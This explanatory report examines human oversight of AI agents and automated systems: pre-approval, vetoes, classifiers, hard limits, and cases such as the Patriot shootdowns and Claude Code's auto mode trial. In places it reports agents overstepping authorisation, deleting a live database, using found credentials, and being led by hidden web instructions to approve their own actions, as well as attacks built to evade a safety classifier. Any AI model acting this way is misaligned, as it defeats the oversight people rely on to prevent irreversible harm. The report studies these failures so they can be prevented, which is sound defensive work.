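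Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, rate the evidence for autonomous replication as "speculative", their lowest category, because the two studies they assessed conflict. Their review covers models only up to mid-2025, so it doesn't establish what newer ones can do. They also argue that researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous capabilities realistically without acting irresponsibly.

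The lack of known cases is somewhat reassuring, because a clumsy early attempt would probably be noticed, particularly if it moved 100 gigabytes at a time. But Uuk and colleagues warn that people may be unable to detect the most severe incidents, attribute them or recover from them. An extra program running on a computer is less obvious than a missing company database, and the computer's owner may never notice it.

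Developers could test for this risk before release, but two of the largest have given such tests less weight. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic removed autonomous replication from the thresholds that trigger one of its stricter safeguard levels, and that OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer delays a release.

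## Which physical actions leave no room for correction?

The owner of an infected server can wipe it and reinstall the software, but nobody can undo an injury or a death. Doctors can treat some physical harm and courts can award compensation, but neither restores the earlier state. Released material is usually just as hard to recover, because gas disperses and a pathogen multiplies in people, much as a self-replicating agent multiplies on computers.

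A program may send a harmful command in milliseconds, but some of the physical processes that follow are slow enough to leave plenty of time to step in. A missile can reach an aircraft within seconds, but a storage tank may take an hour to overflow, and a supplier needs days to make and deliver a piece of DNA. It also matters whether waiting is safe. Holding a DNA order for a day delays an experiment, whereas a crew that spends a minute deciding whether a missile is real may die.

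### Authorising an attack or vetoing it

Military planners distinguish two roles for the person supervising a weapon. The operator may have to authorise each engagement (each use of force against a target) before the weapon fires, or she may only have a veto, in which case it fires unless she stops it in time. The difference matters most when she does nothing, perhaps because she is overloaded or has lost her connection to the weapon, since a weapon she can only veto will still fire.

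Suppose an air-defence system labels 20 approaching objects as missiles. It is right about 18 of them, and the other two are friendly aircraft. The operator has time to check only half, nine missiles and one aircraft, and she judges all ten correctly. If every shot hits, the two rules produce these results:

| | Missiles destroyed | Missiles that get through | Friendly aircraft shot down |
|---|---|---|---|
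| **Operator must authorise** | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| **Operator can only veto** | 18 | 0 | 1 |

A ship's crew under heavy attack might reasonably choose the veto, but that choice would be reckless near a busy civilian airport, where nearly every object is an aircraft. The example also assumes that the operator can tell a missile from an aircraft better than the computer can, which was not true of a US Army crew in Kuwait in 2003.

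### The Patriot shootdowns

The Patriot is a US surface-to-air missile system. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) describes how Patriots shot down two friendly jets, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, during the invasion of Iraq, killing three airmen. In both cases the system had identified the aircraft as an enemy missile. The Patriot is much older than today's AI agents, but its crews had very little time to judge a machine's conclusion, and anyone supervising a fast agent might face the same problem.

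The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry into the first case. On 22 March the Tornado was returning from Iraq and had just begun its descent towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when its radar display wrongly showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar, coming straight at the crew. The system sent the electronic challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. It fired, and the missile killed both men in the Tornado instantly.

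According to the inquiry, the Patriot crew itself decided to launch the missile at the Tornado, so the incident was a failure of rushed authorisation, although people often cite the Patriot incidents as failures of a veto. The crew made the wrong decision because almost everything it knew came from the computer it was supposed to be checking.

The inquiry found several reasons for this:

- The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered many models from around the world, so they were broad enough to fit a descending Tornado. The inquiry thought they should have reflected the known threat from Iraq.
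- The Tornado's transponder, which should have answered the challenge, had a fault that its crew didn't know about. The most likely cause was a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach its headquarters only by radio through another battery, and so could not see the wider picture of the airspace.
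- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted challenge that all coalition aircraft used.
- The army had trained its crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system.

The inquiry also concluded that if the crew had held its fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But if the object had been a real missile, waiting could have killed the crew. I think the remedies that improved the decision before the minute began, such as narrower criteria and a working link to headquarters, were better than telling crews to wait.

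The second shootdown may have been closer to a failed veto. The Register (2004) reports that on 2 April two Patriots hit the F/A-18 of Lieutenant Nathan White, who was returning to his aircraft carrier. In *Army of None* (2018), the defence analyst Paul Scharre writes that the battery was in a mode that fires automatically. An officer ordered the crew to make the launchers ready, apparently intending only to prepare, and the system fired as soon as the launchers were ready. If that is right, the crew had no usable veto, because it didn't realise there was anything to stop. Scharre's account is secondary, so it deserves less weight than the official findings on the Tornado.

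Accountability was slow, and there was little to penalise. According to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), more than a year after the Patriot crew shot down the Tornado, US investigators concluded that the crew had followed its procedures and rules of engagement and had not been negligent. Nobody was charged or disciplined. Bovens's problem of many hands fits well, because the people who wrote the criteria, planned the flight routes and shipped the equipment all contributed. The British inquiry's recommendations, which included checking every aircraft's transponder after take-off, could protect later crews.

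### What US policy requires

The main US rules are in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it permits weapons that choose their own targets. It does not require a human to approve each shot, though many people assume it does.

The directive counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further input from an operator. An "operator-supervised" autonomous weapon lets people stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". This is the veto, with the same timing condition as the formula for response time. A "semi-autonomous" weapon may engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. This is closer to authorisation, but the category includes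 "fire and forget" missiles, which operators may be unable to recall after launch.

Most of the approval for an autonomous weapon comes long before it fires. Three senior officials must approve the weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the military puts it into use. They must verify, among other things, that the weapon completes its engagements within the time and area its operators intend. If it can't do this, it must end the engagement or prompt an operator for further input. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need.

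The review exempts operator-supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against "time-critical or saturation attacks", as long as they target equipment and not people. These are the cases with the least time to correct a mistake. The exemption is sensible if the only alternative to a fast machine is no defence. However, the Patriot's computer had also classified its target as equipment, and two people were in it. The directive excludes autonomous cyber capabilities, so it would not cover a military version of the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

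In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service (2026) still dated the directive's latest update to January 2023. On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) that the Pentagon update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and review it every year. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met that deadline, so the 2023 text may no longer be current.

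The memorandum indicates some of the requirements an update would have to meet. It requires military AI to be "controllable", meaning that people can monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. This is very close to accountability-based oversight, and corrective action may come too late for a missile already in flight. The memorandum also requires that no company be able to disable an AI system the military relies on without the government's knowledge and approval. OpenAI ended the threat from its agents in July by withdrawing the model they ran on, but the government would make that decision for a military agent.

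Analysts disagree somewhat about which systems the directive should cover. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 analysis from a Washington think tank, argues that people take the directive to be about drones and missiles, although the decision to strike increasingly depends on software that combines sensor data and assigns targets. It recommends that the definition include any such software that can select and engage targets without an operator. I find this persuasive, because a person who approves each strike from a software-generated list may know no more than the Patriot crew did. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* favours tightening the existing terms instead, and warns that people routinely confuse semi-autonomous with operator-supervised weapons.

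Militaries are mostly under pressure to reduce human involvement in each action. Most drones need a constant link to an operator, as CSIS points out, and an enemy who jams the link stops the operator from authorising or vetoing an action. A force whose drones can finish the mission alone therefore has an advantage. The Pentagon also plans to have a new Autonomous Warfare Command operating by October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* summarises a separate memo on defences against drones, which tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the system. That memo is about approving equipment, but the same reasoning applies to individual shots.

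Draft UN rules would have required a human to verify, before a strike, any target that AI had identified. The United States and Russia had that requirement removed, according to a September 2026 Washington Post report relayed by UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*. International rules may therefore not require this check. Some researchers are looking for a compromise between requiring human approval for every action and for none. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes that military agents pause for approval once they have used up a set budget of irreversible actions.

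### Human control of nuclear weapons

Governments have gone furthest towards requiring human authorisation with nuclear weapons, where a single mistake could kill millions of people. According to the US account of their meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time the two countries' leaders had said this jointly.

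The statement is a political commitment with no treaty behind it and no means of verification. It covers only the decision itself, so either country could comply while using AI to detect an attack, estimate its size and recommend a response. A leader with perhaps ten minutes to act on a computer's warning would then be in much the same position as the Patriot crew. The commitment is worth having because it rules out a machine that launches on its own, but it does not ensure that the person deciding has an independent way to check the warning.

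### Checking DNA before anyone makes it

In a laboratory there is often much more time. Suppose an agent helping with a biology project designs a DNA sequence and orders it from a commercial supplier. The agent can place the order in a second, but the sequence is only text until the supplier manufactures the molecule. The supplier can therefore check the order first:

1. Software compares the sequence with databases of genes from dangerous pathogens and toxins.
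2. If it finds a worrying match, a specialist examines what the sequence does.
3. The supplier checks who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate reason to want it.
4. The supplier makes and ships the DNA, or refuses.

This is a form of pre-approval that doesn't involve the agent's deployer, so it works even if the deployer monitors nothing or a user runs an open-weight model at home, where nobody else can see its activity. The supplier is better informed than the bank in the forged-invoice example because it sees the sequence, which is the most important fact about the order. Manufacture and delivery already take days, so a few hours of review add little delay for honest customers.

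The check depends on suppliers doing it properly, and in much of the world screening is voluntary. In 2024 the US government made federal research funding conditional on buying from suppliers that screen, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace that policy. In a 2023 test by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 36 of 38 suppliers shipped disguised fragments of the virus behind the 1918 influenza pandemic. No supplier could see what the others had sold, so this is another case where harmless-looking steps can add up to something dangerous.

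AI also makes screening harder. A 2025 study led by Microsoft researchers found that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening software missed many of them. After suppliers updated the software, it caught about 97% of the redesigned versions most likely to work. The researchers tested this on computers without making the toxins, so it is uncertain how many of the missed ones would have been harmful.

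Little public evidence shows how often agents control laboratory equipment directly. Anthropic's usage study found tool calls about moving containers of reactive chemicals, but these may have been simulated. If an agent did control a real robot arm in a laboratory that already had the chemicals, no supplier could intervene before a spill, so the laboratory would need its own check.

### Machines that protect faster than people can

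A compulsory human check can also cause harm. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car covers about 28 metres a second. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to see a hazard and press the brake, the car travels 42 metres before it begins to slow down. With a system that brakes after 0.3 seconds, it travels about 8 metres. That advantage would disappear if the system first needed the driver's permission. The US road safety regulator estimated in 2024 that requiring automatic emergency braking in new cars would save at least 360 lives a year.

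In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. US accident investigators found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and calculated that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before it happened. Uber had designed the software to delay hard braking for one second, to avoid reacting to false alarms, and had switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking. Uber relied on a safety driver, who was looking at her phone. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash, and its own system avoided hitting the pedestrian in 17. These were the manufacturer's simulations, but they suggest that replacing a fast automatic safeguard with human supervision made the car more dangerous.

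Factories and power stations have long relied on automatic protection. In a chemical plant, a safety instrumented system has its own sensors, controller and valves, separate from those that run the process, and shuts the process down if the pressure passes a set limit. If an agent running the plant sets the wrong temperature, the protective system responds to the rising pressure regardless of what the agent intended, who deployed it or whether its command was authorised. British nuclear regulators generally expect a reactor's automatic protection to work for about 30 minutes without human help, so that operators have time to understand the fault before they act.

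Automatic protection is most reliable when it has a simple measurement to act on and a safe state to move to. Unlike an aircraft in flight, a plant can usually stop, although an unnecessary shutdown is expensive and sometimes risky. On the Boeing 737 MAX, software pushed the nose down when a single sensor indicated that it was too high. Faulty sensor readings contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. Pilots could override the software, but Boeing had overestimated how fast they could do it. It had assumed that they would recognise the problem and begin to counter it within about four seconds, although one of its own test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator.

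A protective system also has to be out of reach of whatever it protects against. In 2017, attackers broke into the safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and tried to reprogram them, but made a mistake that caused the controllers to shut the plant down. An agent with access to both a process and its safety controllers could issue wrong or malicious commands that create a danger and disable the protection against it.

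## Does human approval before the action work?

A DNA supplier has time to check an order because nobody is at risk until it makes and ships the DNA. Pre-approval creates similar time for other actions by making the agent wait. The action can't cause harm until a reviewer approves it, so it doesn't matter how quickly harm would follow. The owner in the forged-invoice example could spend an hour checking the €4,000 payment before any money moved.

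In a typical approval system, software classifies each action the agent proposes. If the class requires approval, the system pauses the agent and shows a reviewer the proposed action, ideally with evidence of what it would do. The reviewer allows or refuses the action. If she refuses, the agent has to stop or find another way.

The evidence a reviewer sees matters as much as the pause for approval. At PocketOS, a reviewer would have learned almost nothing from a request to delete a volume with a meaningless identifier. She would have needed to know that the volume held the live database and that deleting it would also delete the backups. The owner with the forged invoice needs to see the new account number beside the one she paid last time. If the agent writes the summary, the reviewer is relying on the system she is supposed to check, as the Patriot crew did.

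### Magentic-UI's action guard

Magentic-UI is a research prototype from Microsoft in which a person works alongside agents that browse the web, run code and handle files. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, describe an "action guard" that examines every action before an agent carries it out. The developer labels each type of action in advance:

| Label | Example | What happens |
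|---|---|---|
| Always irreversible | Uploading a file | The user must approve it |
| Maybe irreversible | Clicking a button | A language model decides whether to ask the user |
| Never irreversible | Scrolling a page | The agent goes ahead |

The middle label is for actions whose effects vary, such as a click, which could open a menu or buy a plane ticket. A language model judges these actions, using the proposed action and the history of the session. Its instructions list four things to consider: consequences for the user's safety or security, changes that are irreversible or complicated to undo, effects on data, privacy or the system, and effects on other people. If any of these applies, or if the judge is unsure, the guard asks the user. In the instructions' examples, submitting a form, sending an email and making a purchase need approval, but an ordinary web search doesn't. The instructions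 are less clear about files, because one example requires approval for code that creates files the user hasn't approved, and another exempts creating files.

Mozannar and colleagues watched 12 people use the system for an hour each, on tasks such as ordering a pizza. Six thought it unnecessary to approve adding an item to the shopping cart. Two found the number of requests about right, and two would have accepted more than necessary. Participants did want to approve payments, emails and subscriptions. Four wanted the option to change the agent's next action, as well as approve or reject it. One noticed that the agent was looking up aquarium prices on an unofficial website but trusted it anyway.

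The researchers also tried 24 attacks and risky requests, including fake browser updates and web pages with hidden instructions for the agent. None succeeded against the default settings, but several safeguards were active at once, so the result doesn't show how much the approval requests contributed. When a user approved an agent's request to read a private key, the agent still couldn't read it, because the key was outside the agent's isolated environment.

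In an experimental version with the safeguards switched off, hidden instructions got the agent to log into its own web interface and approve its own actions. Approval only works if the request reaches the reviewer through something the agent can't operate, such as an app on the reviewer's phone that the agent has no login for.

### Actions the reviewer never sees

A reviewer can refuse only what the guard shows her, so:

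share of harmful actions stopped = share shown to the reviewer × share of those that she refuses

Suppose an agent proposes 100 harmful actions. The developer has labelled 10 of them as always reversible, and the judge lets through another 10. The other 80 reach the reviewer. If she refuses all of them, the system stops 80% of the harmful actions, and if she refuses half, it stops 40%. However careful she is, she can't stop the other 20, because she never sees them.

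A wrong label does more damage than an occasional mistake by the judge, because it lets through every action of that type until somebody corrects it. Loading a web page can leak private data, as in the attacks that Waghmare and Sufi replayed, even though it looks like an obvious candidate for the "never" label. A label fixed in advance also can't account for circumstances, such as whether the backup an agent wants to delete will soon be needed.

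Mozannar and colleagues did not measure how often their guard makes such mistakes. Developers can reduce these mistakes by sending every doubtful action to the user, but then the user has to answer many more requests, most of them about harmless actions.

### A trial with 1,053 testers

The strongest test of human reviewers in these sources comes from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the result. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) explains that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, originally asked for approval before every file write and shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). Anthropic introduced auto mode as an alternative, in which an automated classifier checks each action and is meant to block those that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes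 back to asking the user.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (7 August 2026) compares the classifier with human reviewers. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 professional testers for what they knew was a coding study. The testers worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and nothing dangerous ran in either case.

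The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 that a tester approved, while testers refused only six that the classifier allowed. The remaining figures follow from these:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
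| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The table suggests that adding a human reviewer after the classifier would have helped very little. Of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, the testers caught six, or about 5%. They caught nearly 15% of those it blocked, so people seem to have had more trouble with the commands that the classifier missed. Requiring both to approve each command would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone.

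With this many testers, chance alone would move the 13.6% by only about two percentage points either way, but the study's design adds much more uncertainty. Testers had no code or customers of their own to lose, which may have made them careless, but they also knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful. The commands were also clearly dangerous, so reviewers would presumably do worse with a forged invoice, where the payment looks exactly like a legitimate one.

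Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked in the trial. That number matters because a classifier that blocked every command would catch all the dangerous ones but be useless. At Gusto, a payroll company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions have at least one block. This suggests the classifier lets most work continue, but it doesn't show how many of the blocks were justified.

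The company sells Claude Code, so it gains if customers accept the result. It says that auto mode users at its business customers complete about 25% more proposed code changes. It published the trial in a product announcement, without the full data outsiders would need to check the analysis. Still, it gives the denominators and describes the design clearly enough for others to repeat the trial, and the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for modest flaws to explain.

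The company's other evidence is weaker. Anthropic had a model grade real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. In a separate test by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to hijack each of three Claude models succeeded under auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it, so auto mode had almost no successful attacks to prevent.

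The classifier at first missed 12% of the attacks that Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, designed to beat it. That fell to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier. The attacks were more malicious than an agent's ordinary mistakes, so 7% isn't the classifier's error rate in normal use.

The trial is evidence against relying on a busy person to check actions, not against pre-approval in general, because the classifier also has to allow an action before the agent can take it. However, an automated check is less independent when the same company supplies both the agent and the checker, as their models may misjudge the same situations. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

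### What users do with the requests

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many click through without reading. The figure alone doesn't prove this, because attentive users would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were fine. The trial is much better evidence, since everyone in it saw a command they should have refused.

The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. People may find a plan easier to judge than a shell command, and they review one plan per task instead of dozens of commands. The 39% shows that people engage with plans, but a user can reject a plan because she prefers a different design, so it doesn't show that users would notice a dangerous one.

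Many users turn off some or all approval requests. As of June 2026, about half of Claude Code's command-line users had written standing rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to permit nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. A deployer that relies on human approval should check whether its staff still receive the prompts.

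Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code, which covers a period before auto mode existed, found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of them, while people with about 750 sessions used it in over 40%. More experienced people also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around 10 sessions. A turn runs from when Claude starts working to when it stops.

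Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users check each step beforehand and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but the people who reach 750 sessions may have been more comfortable with autonomous agents from the start. Also, not all interruptions concern safety. In 32% of a large sample, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

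For ordinary coding, letting the agent run and interrupting it when needed is often sensible, because developers can undo most edits. But interruption will often be too slow to prevent irreversible actions, since half of Claude Code's turns last less than about 45 seconds and the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds.

People are also less involved when the work is harder. Among Anthropic's other customers, people were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. The agent can compensate a little by stopping to ask for clarification, which Claude did more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic acknowledges, though, that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

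### Whether fewer requests would help

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the way companies design agents makes people worse at overseeing them. The user has to pursue her own goal while judging whether each step is accurate, safe and consistent with the plan, and the agent produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than she can read them. She begins to approve requests out of habit, which is known as approval fatigue.

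Mitchell and colleagues argue that, over time, the reviewer also loses the knowledge she needs. Somebody who no longer writes code gets less practice at recognising bad code. They take this point from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 described it as an irony of automation that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. As a result, the reviewer handles rare emergencies worst.

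A more speculative concern is that approvals may affect training. If developers treat an approval as a sign that the agent did well, tired reviewers will reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Later versions of the agent could then become better at obtaining approval without becoming safer, even if no developer intended this.

The position paper by Mitchell and colleagues reports no experiment of its own. Much of its evidence comes from older kinds of automation, chatbot use, and users' own accounts. Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks her to authorise actions while a long plan is already under way. Anthropic's trial supports their claim about fatigue. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about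 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. However, a decline within a single session can't show whether skills fade over months.

The usual reply is to ask for approval much less often. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that people cannot approve every action in long chains. It recommends human decisions at defined points, chosen based on how risky, sensitive and reversible the action is. Mitchell and colleagues largely agree, since one of their remedies is to reserve the user's attention for decisions that need human judgement.

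Requiring approval only for irreversible actions would save a lot of time. If an agent makes 1,000 tool calls a day and a proper check takes two minutes, checking every call would take about 33 hours. If 0.8% of the calls are irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample, checking only those eight would take 16 minutes.

However, even rare requests can become routine. If one in 1,000 of these irreversible actions is a serious mistake, the reviewer will see a mistake about every 125 days, so she has little reason to expect one in today's request. Sending her fewer requests would make the work less exhausting, but she would still approve roughly 1,000 correct actions between mistakes.

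Neither Mitchell and colleagues nor Anthropic tested approval reserved for rare, grave actions. Anthropic's trial placed the dangerous command among routine prompts, the arrangement that rare approval would replace. Even so, the 17% is a reason for caution, because testers who had seen few prompts still approved about five in six of the dangerous commands. Fatigue within a session therefore can't be the main reason they missed them. They may not have understood the commands, or may not have thought the prompt could matter. A rare request that clearly stated the consequences might do much better, but someone would need to test that.

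A direct test would not be difficult to design. Researchers could randomly assign developers to review either every agent action before it runs or only the irreversible ones, for several weeks on their own projects. They would then insert a harmless imitation of a dangerous request and compare how often each group refused it. They would also need to count refusals of legitimate requests, because a reviewer could catch every dangerous request by refusing everything.

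Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors, which they call canaries, to see whether reviewers catch them. Airports do this with software that inserts images of fake weapons into luggage scans. Other employers could already do the same, and respond to a missed canary with a break, a change of duties or more training. Canaries also make bad requests less rare, which gives reviewers a reason to keep looking. But they are a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and managers could misuse the scores.

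They also suggest having the reviewer commit to an answer before she sees the agent's. In the forged-invoice example, the system could ask the owner to enter the supplier's account number from her own records before showing her the number on the invoice. This would take some work, but she couldn't approve the fraudster's account by reflex. It seems more promising than another warning message because it brings in information that the agent did not supply.

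The Singapore document would also let deployers relax approval requirements for agents that have proved reliable. This is reasonable for common, minor actions, but an agent would need a very long time to prove itself reliable enough for grave ones. If an agent has made 1,000 deletions without a serious error, its true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about three in 1,000, at 95% confidence. A company might accept that rate for deleting draft documents but not for deleting its only customer database.

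### What EU law requires

The AI Act's *Article 14* requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while in use, with the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice anomalies, stay alert to their own tendency to trust it too much, and disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure.

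Most of these powers resemble a veto more than an authorisation. Article 14 explicitly requires prior human confirmation only when a system identifies somebody remotely from biometric data, such as a face on camera. Two people must then separately verify the match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

These obligations do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, but amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, confirms that date in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, the new date is 2 August 2028.

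The Act does not mention agents as a separate category. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Act's definition of an AI system still covers them, because it includes systems that operate with varying levels of autonomy and influence their surroundings. The paper argues that any technical standard for Article 14 must address the gap in oversight that opens when a system carries out many steps on its own. In early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically about agents, and the relevant standard was still a draft.

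Article 14 gives a good argument for some check before an irreversible action, but it doesn't clearly require a person to approve every one. If oversight has to prevent or minimise harm, a stop button isn't enough for an action that finishes before anyone can press it, and the power to reverse an output doesn't help when the output is irreversible. A developer could answer that the Act says "minimise" as well as "prevent", and that testing and narrow permissions also reduce the risk.

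It also wouldn't apply to many of the agents that have caused trouble so far. In the classification by Nannini and colleagues, an agent that screens job applicants is high-risk. A coding agent like the one at PocketOS normally isn't, and an accounting agent that pays invoices becomes high-risk only if it also assesses people's creditworthiness.

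## What can hard limits and reversible design achieve?

Human approval fails when a reviewer approves a dangerous request without checking it. A hard limit is enforced outside the model, so it doesn't depend on anyone paying attention when the agent acts. Some mistakes will still get through, and reversible design lets people undo them.

### Why an instruction is not a hard limit

Suppose the owner in the forged-invoice example tells her agent never to pay more than €3,000. Her instruction becomes part of the text the model processes, alongside the emails and invoices, and makes a €4,000 payment less likely but not impossible. If the bank refuses agent payments above €3,000, the forged invoice goes unpaid whatever the model outputs.

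In *PARALLAX*, Fokou (2026) argues that written instructions are a weak defence because a model processes them the same way as an attacker's text and can't reliably tell the two apart. Instructions also become less effective in long conversations, and an attack on one agent can spread to others that read its output. But instructions and safety training do have some effect. In Fokou's trial runs, three widely used models refused every harmful request, with or without written safety rules.

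*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of instructions alone. The researchers collected 44 documented cases in which an agent did more than its user had authorised, and developed them into 286 tasks. Each task lists specific actions that would exceed the agent's authority. In one, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult an online forum. The agent may read the forum but not post from the user's account.

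The researchers ran every task with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3. They tested each model at low and high reasoning effort in three harnesses, for 6,864 runs in total. They deliberately left out access controls that would have blocked the forbidden actions. Agents took at least one forbidden action in 19.2% of runs, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% depending on the combination of model, effort and harness.

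More reasoning made almost no difference (19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort). The agents also weren't clearly more careful when more was at stake. In matched pairs of tasks, they overstepped in 17.9% of runs when the forbidden action would directly harm someone's safety or privacy, and in 20.8% when it wouldn't, a difference that could be due to chance.

Agents could ask a simulated user for guidance, and that user refused every forbidden action they proposed. Agents overstepped in 14.0% of the runs in which they asked something before finishing and in 21.6% of the runs in which they didn't. Asking may have helped, but the agents chose when to ask, so the runs may have differed in other ways. Some agents evidently asked about one thing and overstepped on another.

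The 19.2% rate does not support Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that a user who delegates five tasks can expect one to go beyond what they authorised, because the tasks are based on cases where agents had already overstepped and are probably harder than ordinary work. The rate also includes harmless actions, such as adding a reaction to the user's own proposed code change. *SNARE* (2026) reports a nearly identical 19.51% for coding agents, but it used scenarios designed to provoke overstepping, so the match is probably a coincidence.

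Clear instructions can greatly reduce unrequested actions. In *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), Claude Code took unrequested actions in 0.0% of scenarios when the prompt stated what it was allowed to do, and in 17.1% of the same scenarios without that statement. The reported significance level implies only about 76 pairs of scenarios, so the true rate with the statement could still be as high as about 4%. A clear instruction is worth writing, but a 4% chance of overstepping would be far too high for an agent that can delete a company's only database.

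### Withheld permissions

An agent with no way to delete the live database can't delete it, however fast it works and whatever an attacker has told it. Of the four kinds of limit discussed here, a withheld permission gives the most complete protection, if it really is withheld. It wasn't at PocketOS, which thought it had issued a token for managing web domains. An agent may also find somebody else's credentials, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did. And some permissions are necessary for the job. The owner's agent has to be able to pay invoices, so she can't withhold that ability to stop it from paying a forged one.

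PARALLAX, Fokou's design, applies this kind of limit to the whole agent by splitting it into two programs. One contains the model but can't open files, run commands or use tools. It can only send proposed actions to the other program, which checks them and carries out those that pass. Each time the system starts, the first program attempts several things it shouldn't be able to do, such as writing a file, and the system doesn't run if any attempt succeeds. Before giving an agent a new token, a company could similarly test whether the token gives access to anything it shouldn't.

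### Caps on amount or rate

In the runaway-payments example, an agent sends $5,000 twice a second and the company takes three minutes to stop it. If the bank enforces a $50,000 cap, the agent sends ten payments in five seconds and the bank refuses the rest. If the company recalls 80% of the money either way, it loses $10,000 with the cap instead of $360,000 without it. Even if the company takes three hours to respond, the agent can't send more than $50,000. The limits that US brokers must apply to orders before they reach an exchange work the same way.

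The cap is much less effective if the agent can split the sum. With four accounts that each have a $50,000 cap, it can send $200,000, and the permanent loss rises to $40,000. The same happens if it starts four sub-agents with separate allowances. A daily cap also resets, so a fraud that takes $50,000 a day and goes unnoticed for 20 days costs $1 million before any recalls.

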